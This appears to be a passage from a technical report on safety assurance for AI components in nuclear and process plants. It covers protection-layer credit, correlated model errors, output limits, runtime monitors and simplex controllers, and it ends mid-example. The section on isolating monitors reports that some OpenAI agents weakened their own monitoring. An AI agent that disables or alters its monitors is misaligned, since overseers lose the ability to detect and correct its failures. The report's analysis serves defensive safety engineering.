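It is easy to claim too early that an AI's failure is tolerable. The three regulators give the example of an AI that analyses maintenance data from the turbine plant of a nuclear power station and decides whether staff can do some maintenance less often. The AI has no safety function, but if it cuts maintenance that the turbine needs, the turbine may trip (shut down unexpectedly) more often. A turbine trip can cause the reactor to trip, and each reactor trip places a demand on the protection system.

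Suppose that such trips rise from 0.5 to 1 a year, and that the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. These figures are only illustrative. The rate of unprotected events, in which the reactor needs protection and does not get it, is the trip rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand:

- Before the AI: 0.5 × 1/10,000 = 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years
- With the AI: 1 × 1/10,000 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years

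The AI has doubled the rate without changing the protection system. This has the same effect as making the protection system twice as likely to fail on demand. Other layers may still prevent a release of radioactivity, but they too now face twice as many demands from this cause.

An analyst who stopped the trace at the turbine because the turbine has no safety function would miss all of this. The analyst has to continue the trace to the reactor protection system, and should record both that this system stops the error and how often it has to act. The dutyholder can then no longer claim that the AI's failure is tolerable whatever else happens, because the argument depends on the protection system preventing harm.

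Operating experience might take years to reveal the problem. At the old rate, the plant would average two trips in four years. If the true rate had doubled and trips occurred independently, there would still be about a 24% chance of two or fewer in that time. A dutyholder would learn sooner by also monitoring the turbine's condition and the maintenance that the AI removes.

TR 5469 places this kind of AI at usage level C, and its example is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. AI that finds turbine faults early could reduce the number of trips, but AI that raises many false alarms might increase it. Adelard's *Route Map* lists AI for preventive maintenance among the applications that could pose minimal safety risk. This fits the regulators' example only because Adelard requires the dutyholder to show that the AI does not interfere with the safety functions,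 with evidence that its failures do not put undue stress on the safety system.

### The 2023 structural integrity trial

In the 2023 pilot, the regulators and industry had already considered how the role of AI should vary with the consequences of failure. One of the pilot's two applications concerned structural integrity, the ability of components to carry their loads without failing. The proposed AI would help find defects before a component failed. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, were detecting about 90% of defects. The AI could act as an adviser that recommended items for inspection, or as a supervisor whose judgement that an item needed no inspection would be final.

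The participants compared four workflows:

- Without AI, inspection results go to a panel of people, who make the decision.
- With AI as an input, the panel receives the AI's interpretation alongside the inspection results.
- With AI in place of the panel, the AI makes individual decisions that people can review.
- With continuous monitoring, the AI receives a stream of data and makes decisions that nobody reviews.

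The same interpretation error has very different effects in these workflows. When the AI is only an input, the panel can compare the AI's interpretation with the original results. The drawing of the last workflow shows no step between a wrong interpretation and a wrong decision. The participants expected human experts to keep making highly significant decisions, with AI supplying some of the evidence. They suggested that one panel member could represent the AI in discussions. They thought AI might make decisions itself, at least initially, where those decisions had no safety, security or environmental significance.

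A separate workshop considered how far machine learning could support the safety case for a component. ONR and the Environment Agency report that the acceptable role became smaller as the component's safety significance rose:

| Safety significance of the component | Possible role of machine learning |
|---|---|
| Low | Inform automated processes and test ideas in a safe environment |
| Higher | Optimise safety margins, if engineers treat the uncertainty conservatively |
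| Highest | Provide insight into component data and existing margins, but hardly ever the main argument |

This is because different components need different kinds of evidence. For components that must be highly reliable, ONR favours a deterministic approach in its guidance, in which engineers show that the component can withstand defined conditions with a margin. The pilot's participants thought it would be hard to establish how conservative an AI's output was, so engineers could not easily rely on it to set that margin. For less critical components that degrade in well-understood ways, AI and plant data might support the case more directly through estimates of probability.

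These conclusions came from workshop discussions about proposed systems. The participants did not test an AI at each level of significance, and the regulators did not adopt the grading as a formal position. The grading is still useful for finding reliance that is easy to miss, because a safety case can depend on an AI that controls nothing. For a component of the highest significance, the dutyholder can check for this by removing the AI's results from the case. If the main argument still holds, the AI is providing additional insight. Otherwise, the case relies on the AI, even if a panel of experts makes every decision.

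## When does another layer of protection reduce dependence on the AI?

A dutyholder who claims that another layer would stop the AI's errors has to show how many. A layer that catches 99% of ordinary faults may catch far fewer of the faults the AI misses, because the same poor image or unusual weld can cause both to miss a fault.

Engineers in oil, gas and chemicals use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for this problem. The analyst estimates how often an initiating event happens, such as a valve sticking open, and multiplies that frequency by each layer's chance of failing. The analyst includes a layer only if it meets strict criteria.

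### Five tests for a layer

In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the vapour exploded. The UK's Process Safety Leadership Group later wrote in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* that a layer of protection has to be effective, auditable, and independent of both the initiating event and every other layer. To be effective, it must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A high-level alarm only detects the danger, so the group gives it credit only together with the operator who responds and the valve or pump that stops the flow.

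For a layer that protects against an AI component's errors, the criteria become five tests:

1. It detects the error.
2. It covers the dangerous direction of error.
3. It acts before the error causes harm.
4. It does not share the AI's data, sensors or assumptions.
5. The operator can test it, and keeps doing so.

A layer can miss an error because it lacks the information needed to detect it. A thin crack lying across an X-ray beam barely shows on film, so even a skilled second reader of the same film has little chance of finding it.

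Many checks catch the AI's errors in only one direction. Having a person inspect every weld the AI rejects prevents needless repairs but doesn't catch flawed welds the AI has cleared. The credit a layer gets also depends on the type of harm. The wall around a fuel tank can keep spilled petrol out of the ground, but the leadership group gives it no credit against an explosion because it doesn't stop a vapour cloud from forming.

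A layer that works can still be ruled out if it acts too late. The group counts overflow detection only if staff can stop the flow before the vapour reaches an ignition source. A weld inspection has to find the flaw before the plant relies on the weld.

Independence is the hardest test to pass. In the simplest form of LOPA, a proposed layer gets no separate credit if it shares a sensor, a valve or an operator with another layer. Analysts can instead argue that the layer is "sufficiently" independent, but they must then study how each element could fail. Process Improvement Institute (2020), a process safety consultancy, counts the entire sub-system as part of the layer, including the bypasses and the small valves on the pressure connections. In slides on how it judges these claims, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2016) would refuse credit if the operator relied on the ordinary control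 system's sensor or had other demands on their time.

For an AI component, the sub-system includes the training images, the people who labelled them and the camera or film. Adelard points out that a monitor trained on the same data as the AI shares its weaknesses. A person who has already seen the AI's answer may not be independent of it either.

The last test covers the layer's whole life. The leadership group wants operators to work out how a layer's performance could degrade, what to check and how often. It gives no credit for occasional, ad hoc checks.

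The table below applies the tests to some possible layers behind software that reads weld radiographs. The entries are illustrative.

| Possible layer | If the AI clears a flawed weld | Credit against missed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model reads the same image | The copy clears it too | None |
| A different model reads the same image | It may find the flaw, unless the image hides it | Some, after tests on the AI's own errors |
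| A person checks every rejected weld | Nobody looks at the cleared weld | None |
| Ultrasonic equipment inspects every weld | It may find flaws that barely show on film | The most, if inspectors work without the AI's result |

### Limits on credit

A layer that passes all the tests still gets only limited credit. Engineers express the credit as a risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by the probability of failure on demand. A relief valve that fails once in 100 demands has a factor of 100. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses that value for relief valves in its standard book on LOPA. The book gives the plant's ordinary control system a factor of 10, and only when that system has no part in the initiating event.

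IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) requires the risk reduction factor for an ordinary control system to be below 10 unless engineers design it to the same standard as a safety system. According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, the later edition keeps a limit of 10 and allows the control system to be counted no more than twice in any one accident scenario.

The leadership group also does not let analysts assume that the control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), even if the plant's own records show a lower rate. One reason is that staff may make small changes to ordinary control software without the re-evaluation that a safety system would require. Retraining an AI component creates the same problem.

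IEC wrote these limits for conventional equipment, not AI. But if ordinary control software can be credited with a factor of at most 10, it is hard to see why a second AI model, which is harder to assure, should be credited with more without unusually good evidence.

### Calculating the harm rate

With one layer behind the AI, the calculation is:

harm rate = demands per year × chance that the AI errs dangerously × chance that the layer fails given that error

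Suppose the AI faces 1,000 demands a year, such as flawed welds. It errs dangerously on 2% of them, and the layer misses 1% of those errors. The AI then makes 20 dangerous errors a year, and 0.2 of them get through, or one every five years.

The layer also limits the damage that a much worse AI could do, and in this sense it reduces dependence on the AI. If the AI were wrong on every demand and the layer still missed 1% of the errors, there would be 10 events a year instead of 1,000.

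Now suppose that 10% of the AI's errors have a cause that also defeats the layer, such as badly exposed film. Two of the 20 errors each year then get through. The layer also misses 1% of the other 18, or 0.18, so the total is about 2.2 events a year. The layer therefore misses 10.9% of the AI's errors, although a test on unrelated faults would still show a miss rate of 1%.

| Change to the system with the shared cause | Events a year |
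|---|---|
| No change | 2.18 |
| Halve all the AI's errors, including those with the shared cause | 1.09 |
| Halve the AI's errors by removing only those without the shared cause | 2.08 |
| Make the layer ten times better at catching errors without the shared cause | 2.02 |
| Stop the shared cause from defeating the layer | 0.20 |

Removing the shared cause helps far more than halving the AI's error rate. Developers would have to cut that rate from 2% to about 0.18% to get the same result by improving the AI alone. Halving it achieves little if the extra training fixes only errors that the layer would have caught anyway.

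The same arithmetic can help an operator choose between layers. A layer that misses 5% of the AI's errors but shares no cause with the AI lets through one event a year, less than half as many as the layer that seemed to miss only 1%. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that researchers working to keep advanced AI systems safe should often prefer a less reliable method whose failures are unrelated to those of the others. In their example, ten layers that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in 10 billion cases if they are independent, but once in ten if perfectly correlated.

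An operator has to measure the layer's miss rate on errors the AI has actually made. The layer must catch 299 out of 299 such errors to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of them. At 20 errors a year, collecting that many would take about 15 years of operation. Showing that the layer misses no more than 10% takes only 29 errors, all caught, and a test of that size would be enough to reveal many serious shared causes of failure. Developers can speed this up by saving every error from the AI's trials and running it through the layer, provided that errors in trials resemble errors in service.

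### Common cause failure and the beta factor

If a badly exposed film makes both the AI and the layer behind it fail, that is a common cause failure. IEC requires designers to assess such failures across all the layers, considering the layers' independence, diversity and physical separation. It gives the example of plugging that could affect both the relief valves and the shutdown system's sensors.

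A common cause can defeat several layers that seemed independent. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how the break-up and the fall defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. The fourth, a simple low-voltage switch, prevented a detonation. Multiplying four small failure probabilities, as if the failures were independent, would have badly underestimated the risk.

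Engineers often allow for common causes with a beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that affect all its duplicates at once. If each of two identical valves fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is roughly:

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

Suppose each of two identical valves fails once in 100 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000. If β, the share of failures that come from common causes, is 5%, both fail about once in 1,700. Adding a third identical valve reduces the rate at which all of them fail only to about once in 2,000, because the common causes disable it too. More copies cannot bring the rate below β*p*, where *p* is the failure rate of a single valve.

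For copies of one trained model, β is effectively 100% for errors in the model's judgement, because a second copy given the same image repeats every mistake. The second copy protects only against faults such as a failed computer. Kenexis similarly says that a standby controller does not count as redundancy in a control system.

If the copies receive different images of the same weld, they may occasionally disagree, but they still share the gaps in their training. Small changes to the image don't remove these gaps either.

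Different models lie somewhere between identical copies and independent layers, and no standard value of β exists for them. Comparing their outputs doesn't provide one, because a test that looks for disagreement won't detect a faulty sensor that causes several neural networks to make the same mistake. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a literature review, raised this problem and found no method in the papers it covered for identifying or defending against such failures.

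### How often different models make the same errors

Researchers have since measured how much the errors of different models overlap. Many report a correlation, which is 0 when the errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects it to the chance that both models are wrong. If the models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, that chance is:

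*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The result can never exceed the error rate of the better model. For a model with a 2% error rate and a second model with a 1% error rate as the layer behind it, 1,000 demands a year would give these results:

| Correlation between errors | Events a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.26 | 3.8 |
| 0.36 | 5.2 |
| 0.60 | 8.6 |
| 0.70 (the highest possible here) | 10 |

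Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the joint failure rate eight times as high. When errors are rare, nearly all joint failures come from the correlation.

The values of 0.26, 0.36 and 0.60 come from experiments, though on models with different tasks and usually much higher error rates. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained networks to recognise handwritten characters and small photographs. The highest value comes from these networks, whose errors had a correlation close to 0.60 even with separate training data, designs and starting values. Training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks then became less accurate. Giving the networks views of a three-dimensional digit from different directions helped more, but the system still performed far worse than independent networks would.

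In a more recent experiment, Nagao and Machida (2026, *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*) ran several object detectors on images of complete driving scenes from a simulator. They counted missed objects and false detections, and calculated the share that every detector got wrong.

| Arrangement | Average share that every version got wrong |
|---|---|
| One model, one camera | 19.4% |
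| Two closely related models, one camera | 14.5% |
| Two models of different design, one camera | 7.8% |
| Five different models, one camera | 4.4% |
| One model, five cameras | 9.7% |

Both two-model rows pair the original detector, YOLOv8n, with another model. Adding YOLOv11n, a close relative, removed only a quarter of the shared errors, while adding FCOS, which has a different design, removed more than half. If all five models had erred independently at the first model's rate, they would have been wrong together only about 0.03% of the time. Part of the improvement comes from how it is measured, because each added model adds its own false detections to the total.

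The extra cameras helped less than the extra models, which seems to conflict with Gottschalk and colleagues' result. But the five cameras were of the same type and sat within 60 centimetres of the central one, so whatever hid an object from one would often hide it from the others. A different kind of instrument, such as a gamma detector checking waste that a camera has sorted, might do much better.

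Language models also share many errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true. Using classifiers that read the models' internal activity, they found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell much less, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and rose slightly with another type of classifier. Correlation explained only about half of the shared errors in this experiment because individual error rates were high. The share of false claims accepted by both models ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so knowing that two models come from different suppliers is little help in predicting how well a given pair will work.

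If two models are both wrong but give different answers, the disagreement at least reveals a problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another, about double the researchers' baseline rates, or more. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. An operator who upgrades both models could therefore reduce each model's errors while increasing the proportion they share.

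On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

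None of these experiments involved weld readers or nuclear waste, and the figures vary too much between tasks for a dutyholder to reuse them. Still, the results make independence a poor default assumption for two AI models. A dutyholder who wants to claim credit for a second model needs to measure the errors those two models share, on data like the plant's own.

The choice of measure also affects how good the pair looks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes "redundancy effectiveness", the reliability gain from a majority vote as a fraction of the gain expected if the versions were independent. A similar measure gives about 90% for the earlier example, because the layer with the shared cause still reduces 20 events a year to 2.2. However, that harm rate is 11 times what the dutyholder would have calculated by assuming independence.

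### Complexity and false comfort

Extra layers can also make a plant less safe. They add equipment that can fail and alarms that may be false, and people may take less care because they expect another layer to catch their mistakes. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that AI could needlessly complicate a simple system, and a second AI to check it would add more complexity.

The fuel industry provides some support for this objection. The leadership group warns that operators may come to rely on software that was only meant to assist them, which makes the reliability claimed for those operators unrealistic. It also describes how a failed layer can increase harm. If the overflow detection has failed and staff follow procedures by going to investigate a possible leak, more people may be near the vapour cloud when it ignites.

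More models also produce more disagreements to resolve. In Nagao and Machida's experiment, the share of detections that every model got right fell from 80.6% with one model to 62.8% with five. Under all three voting rules they tried, the combined output of the five models scored lower than the best single model.

Complacency would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of a layer, though. In the worked example, even the layer with the shared cause stops 89% of the AI's errors, so the AI's dangerous error rate would have to rise from 2% to more than 18% before the plant was worse off than with no layer.

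The greater danger is that the operator removes an existing layer when adding the new one. Suppose the AI makes 20 errors a year, and an existing check that shares no cause with them misses 5%, so one event a year gets through. The operator replaces this check with a second AI model that missed only 1% of faults in testing. The safety case would then show 0.2 events a year. But if 10% of the first model's errors have a cause that also makes the second model miss them, the true rate would be about 2.2, more than double what it was before the change.

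This is a reason to choose layers carefully and to keep an old check until its replacement has passed the five tests. The three regulators suggest that using the simplest possible technology alongside the AI may be effective in many applications, because engineers can analyse how simple technology fails. A second model that fails the independence test may still be useful for drawing attention to doubtful welds. Similarly, the leadership group allows software that helps operators fill tanks to count towards the reliability of the operator who uses it, but not as a separate layer.

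## Can fixed limits and automatic monitors contain the AI's errors?

A fixed limit is one of the simplest layers of protection an operator can put around an AI component. If conventional equipment keeps the AI's output within a range where every value is safe, nobody has to predict when the AI will be wrong. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that such limits may let operators trust the wider system rather than the AI component, and may eliminate the consequences of unexpected AI failures.

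Adelard gives several ways to set the limits. The output format may be enough, since a 16-bit integer can take only 65,536 values. Conventional software can cap the output, or a physical stop can keep a valve from opening too far.

### A cooling flow between fixed limits

Suppose an AI component chooses the flow of cooling water for a hot process, with the aim of saving pumping energy. The process gives off 840 kW of heat. The water enters at no more than 20 °C and has to leave below 60 °C. It takes 4.2 kJ to warm 1 kg of water by 1 °C, so:

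outlet temperature = inlet temperature + heat load ÷ (4.2 × flow)

A conventional controller accepts any flow request from the AI between 8 and 12 kg/s. It raises lower requests to 8, reduces higher ones to 12, and uses 10 if no request arrives. The water leaves at up to 45 °C at the lowest flow and about 37 °C at the highest. A separate trip, with its own thermometer, shuts off the heat if the outlet reaches 57 °C.

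The dutyholder doesn't have to show that the AI chooses well, but does have to prove three things:

- Every flow from 8 to 12 kg/s is safe whenever the AI is in use, including during start-up.
- The controller applies the limits to every request, and the AI cannot change them.
- No single fault can disable both the limits and the trip.

The calculation then no longer depends on the AI's error rate. Suppose the AI always requests a dangerously low flow, the limits fail once in 100 years, and the trip fails once in 1,000 demands. The water would overheat about once in 100,000 years. A better AI might save more energy, but the safety case would not rely on it.

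The proof gets harder if the AI controls more than one quantity. Suppose it can also raise the heat load to 1,400 kW. At the usual flow of 10 kg/s, the water would leave at 53 °C, which is acceptable, but at 8 kg/s it would leave at 62 °C. Each setting is safe when the other is at its usual value, but the two together are not. To keep the outlet at or below 55 °C, the controller would need a heat load limit that falls with the flow, to about 1,180 kW at 8 kg/s. With ten quantities, there are 1,024 combinations of highest and lowest values alone, and the worst case may occur at intermediate values.

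A sequence of individually safe values can also cause damage. If the AI switched between 8 and 12 kg/s every minute, the outlet temperature would change by about 8 °C more than 500,000 times a year, which might fatigue the metal. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, warn that a monitor may not detect unstable outputs that all stay within the permitted range. In this example, the controller could limit changes to 0.5 kg/s an hour, which would allow about 1,100 full swings a year.

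Some sequences of commands use up a resource that the system needs later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing checks on self-driving vehicles focus on local safety, such as avoiding a collision, rather than on whether a command leaves enough of the vehicle's remaining budget to finish its mission. In a plant, a series of individually acceptable flows might drain a tank that supplies emergency cooling, so the controller may also need a limit on total use.

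Adelard's random number generator would also be safe within these limits, so the dutyholder needs separate evidence that the AI is useful. A fair test would compare the AI with a fixed flow of 10 kg/s, or with a simple formula that adjusts the flow to the heat load. Pumping power rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so running at 8 instead of 10 kg/s would nearly halve it. Narrowing the limits to between 9.5 and 10.5 kg/s would make safety easier to prove, but the AI could then save at most about 14% of the pumping power, which might not be enough to justify using it.

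Output limits give little protection in the sandbox applications. A weld reader can only clear a weld or reject it, so a limit on its output cannot distinguish a wrong answer from a right one. In the sludge application, a maximum fill level that was safe for any credible sludge would make a wrong estimate harmless, but it would also leave little reason to make the estimate.

### Three kinds of monitor

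When fixed limits would be too restrictive, the operator can give the AI more freedom and use monitors to detect problems. Adelard describes three kinds of monitor, which the table applies to the cooling example. The recovery actions in the table are illustrative.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the AI's inputs and surroundings are within the range it can handle | The water enters above 25 °C, the highest temperature in the AI's tests | Change to a fixed flow of 10 kg/s |
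| Health | Whether the AI's internal state suggests uncertainty or strain | A tiny change in a sensor reading produces a very different request | Hold the last steady flow briefly, then change to the fixed flow |
| Behaviour | Whether the AI's output stays within set bounds | The AI requests 6 kg/s | Use the nearest permitted flow |

A monitor is useful only if the plant can recover in time. Bloomfield and colleagues list several recovery actions: correcting the system's course, reducing its speed or capability, pausing it in a safe state, or abandoning the task. They expect conventional software to carry out these actions, because engineers can test it by established methods. The right action depends on the plant. Stopping is often safest for a vehicle, but stopping the cooling water here would be dangerous. If the recovery action is to hand control to a person, that person has to be ready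 to take over.

Adelard uses three regions to decide when a monitor should act. In the safe region, the system cannot cause harm. In the effective region, tests and specifications indicate that the AI does its job. The operational envelope covers the conditions the operator expects in normal use and should lie inside both other regions.

In the cooling example, suppose the water normally enters at 8 to 20 °C, and developers have tested the AI from 5 to 25 °C. Water at 26 °C would be outside the effective region but still in the safe region, because even the lowest flow would keep the outlet at 51 °C. The environment monitor should switch to the fixed flow because the AI might waste energy. At 33 °C, the lowest flow would produce an outlet temperature of 58 °C, and the trip would have to act.

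Adelard warns that an AI may still fail on unusual inputs well inside its effective region. A monitor that checks only the region's boundary will not detect those failures.

### What the monitors can miss

An environment monitor is simple when it only needs to measure temperature, but it is much harder to decide automatically whether an image is suitable for an AI component. Some monitors are designed to detect inputs unlike the training data, but they learn what is familiar from that same data, so they share the AI's weaknesses. Some also make the AI's predictions less accurate. Adelard advises dutyholders not to rely heavily on these monitors.

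Controlling the environment may be easier than recognising every unsuitable input. Adelard suggests installing extra lighting and checking that it stays bright enough. Similarly, operators of a weld reader might measure each film's exposure and reject bad films before they reach the AI. This would remove one problem that can cause both the AI and a second reader to fail. Operators could go further and restrict the AI to inputs they have already tested, but they would lose its ability to deal with new ones.

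Health monitors usually depend on the AI itself, which is a different weakness. In one method that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, software makes many slightly altered copies of an input, mostly changing the features that matter most to the answer, and counts how many get the same answer as the original. Low agreement suggests that the answer is fragile, but high agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the AI may give the same wrong answer to every copy of an unfamiliar input. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore use the method only alongside other monitors.

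Behaviour monitors need limits that suit the circumstances. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose maximum safe speed falls in bad weather, so its monitor also needs reliable information about the weather. They warn that monitors that intervene too readily can make the wider system less safe, for example by tripping a reactor needlessly.

A monitor has to pass the same five tests as any other layer to receive credit in a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues keep AI out of the monitors in their template because engineers might be unable to verify it.

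### Checking an output before anyone uses it

For some tasks, conventional software cannot find a good answer but can check whether a proposed one is acceptable. Adelard's examples of such checks are modelling a design that an AI has produced and testing a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a computer model of the real plant. The AI can then fail most of the time, as long as it produces one good answer and the check can identify it.

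An operator can get a usable design from an AI whose proposals are mostly wrong if a reliable check screens them. Suppose an AI proposes 100 layouts for radiation shielding, and only five are acceptable. If a dose calculation accepts all the good layouts and wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the bad ones, then on average five good layouts and about 0.1 bad ones pass.

The AI's failure rate still matters. About 2% of the accepted layouts are bad, compared with 0.1% if half of the proposals had been good. The check may also perform worse on the AI's proposals than on ordinary designs. If the AI searches for the layout with the lowest calculated dose, it may find one that scores well only because of an error in the calculation. The operator could reduce this risk by rechecking the chosen layout with a different method.

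This approach works only when checking an answer is easier than producing it and there is time to check. It suits design and planning better than weld inspection, where checking the answer means inspecting the weld again.

### A simple controller that can take over

Designers can also pair a complex controller with a simple, trusted one, an arrangement called the simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, that normally runs the system; a safe controller that can bring the system back from danger or stop it; and a safety monitor that decides when to switch between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends simplex as the layer that protects learning-enabled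 systems while they run.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover the system. Engineers calculate the set of conditions from which recovery is possible, known as the region of attraction. If they overestimate this region, the monitor switches too late, and if they underestimate it, the safe controller takes over more often than necessary.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicted the robot's position and checked whether a trusted controller could recover from there. The researchers introduced steering faults to force the monitor to act. In 4,000 idealised simulations, predicting one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within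 0.98 m of its path.

The same setting failed on the real robot. The totals below combine three arrangements of the trusted controllers on circular paths of three curvatures.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest deviation | Takeovers | Breaches of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

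The safety proof applied to a mathematical model that left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. A longer prediction compensated for these omissions, but the researchers found the necessary length by experiment, so the proof alone no longer covers the real robot. By the rule of three, even 70 takeovers without a breach show only that fewer than about 4% of takeovers would end in one.

Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network steer the robot around an urban test track, with the monitor looking 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs, the trusted controllers took over about once per run, for no more than 1.05 seconds at a time. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. This suggests that the arrangement can leave a neural network in charge most of the time, but three runs provide little evidence about rare failures.

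In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) showed the drawback of caution more clearly, using simulated driving tests. When they made the AI miss an obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the AI alone and in none with a safety layer. When they moved the obstacle to a neighbouring lane, where it was harmless, the car finished every run with the AI alone but only 10% with a strict safety layer, which kept braking for the obstacle. The car finished 70% of runs when the safety layer could use the AI's information about lane positions.

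That improvement depends on letting the safety layer use an output from the AI it guards against. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the function producing that output neither feeds into the protected function nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition for obstacle detection. However, the guarantee covers only failures of obstacle detection, and the researchers assume that lane detection works. In their experiment, one neural network performed both functions using the same sensors, so an unusual scene might cause both to fail together.

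### Keeping the monitor out of the AI's reach

Nesti and colleagues tried to isolate a small rover's safety functions from its AI by running the two on separate virtual machines, which are software partitions of one computer. Only the safety partition could drive the motors, and it had no internet connection. It lowered the speed limit as the rover approached an obstacle and stopped the rover if it came too close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safety partition triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. It also still limited the speed near the walls during a simulated attack that doubled the AI's maximum speed.

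The separation was incomplete because both sides used distances from the same lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. An obstacle that the lidar could not detect might therefore cause both to fail. The researchers also found that the isolation made the system considerably more complex to design and debug.

Isolation matters even more for AI agents that can run commands or change settings. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. A monitor that an agent can alter is not an independent layer, even if it catches every error in testing, because the agent may disable it as part of a failure. The dutyholder has to keep the monitor's software, settings and records where the agent has no permission to change them.

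Even a well-isolated monitor may act too late. Adelard thinks it unlikely that anyone could identify every sequence of actions a fully autonomous AI could take. Unless something can check the AI's plans in advance, a monitor can react only after the system has entered an unsafe state. Adelard expects such AI to be suitable only where it has no safety significance or where external constraints limit what it can do. For an agent that adjusts plant settings, similar constraints might include physical stops on valves and trip settings that only a person on site can change.

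## Does a person who reviews the AI's output count as a layer of protection?

When software only clears or rejects a weld, fixed limits cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so the dutyholder will probably rely on a person to catch the errors. That person counts as a layer of protection only against errors they see and would notice. In the sandbox's weld application, the radiographer would never see most of the dangerous errors. Experiments in medicine also suggest that reviewers who see an AI's wrong answer often give the same answer.

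### Two models and a radiographer

In the weld application, software would take over the first reading of the films from a radiographer. The inspection looks for pores, wormholes (long gas cavities) and lack of fusion, because such defects could let radioactive material leak. ONR describes two AI models that work in sequence. The first looks for defects and sorts the films into "cleared" and "with defects". The second decides whether each defect is "actionable" or "acceptable".

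A flawed weld can therefore get through if the detection model clears the film or the sorting model rates a serious defect as acceptable. Catching either error depends on the radiographer's review, which ONR describes inconsistently. According to its problem statement, the radiographer reviews every film with an actionable defect and looks at cleared films only periodically. But according to its summary of the application, the radiographer "would only sample review the AI decisions".

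| What the software does with a flawed weld | Radiographer reviews all actionable films and some cleared ones | Radiographer reviews only a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Rates the defect actionable | The radiographer sees the film | The radiographer usually doesn't see the film |
| Finds the defect but rates it acceptable | Probably counts as cleared, so usually nobody sees it | Usually nobody sees it |
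| Clears the film | Usually nobody sees it | Usually nobody sees it |

The two descriptions differ mainly in what happens after a false alarm. A radiographer who reviews every actionable film can prevent needless repairs, but one who reviews only a sample will let most of them go ahead. Under both descriptions, a flaw that the software misses usually goes unseen.

A radiographer who reviews every actionable film may also dismiss a real defect. If the software finds 90 of 100 actionable defects and the radiographer wrongly dismisses 5% of those, only 85.5 remain. The dutyholder has to decide whether its detection target applies before or after the radiographer's review.

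### What the 90% target covers

The target is a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects, shown with 95% confidence, which ONR says is the current industry standard. The smallest test that can show this uses 29 flawed welds, all of which must be detected.

Software that meets the target may still miss one in ten actionable defects. Showing that it meets the target for each of the three defect types would require testing it on 87 flawed welds.

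Both models must be correct for the software to report an actionable defect. If the detection model finds 95% of these defects and the sorting model correctly rates 95% of those it receives, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. If each model reached only 90%, it would be 81%. Testing the models separately also requires more flawed welds, because showing a 95% success rate with 95% confidence takes 59 without an error for each model. Running 29 flawed welds through both models together tests the target directly.

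The test set has no images of sound welds, so software that flagged every film would pass the test perfectly. The training set has none either, and ONR does not explain how the detection model learns what a sound weld looks like. It may learn from the sound metal around each defect, but nobody will know how well that works until the developers test the model on films of sound welds.

The false alarm rate is missing, and it determines how much work the radiographer has. Suppose 100 of 10,000 films show an actionable defect and the software finds 90 of them.

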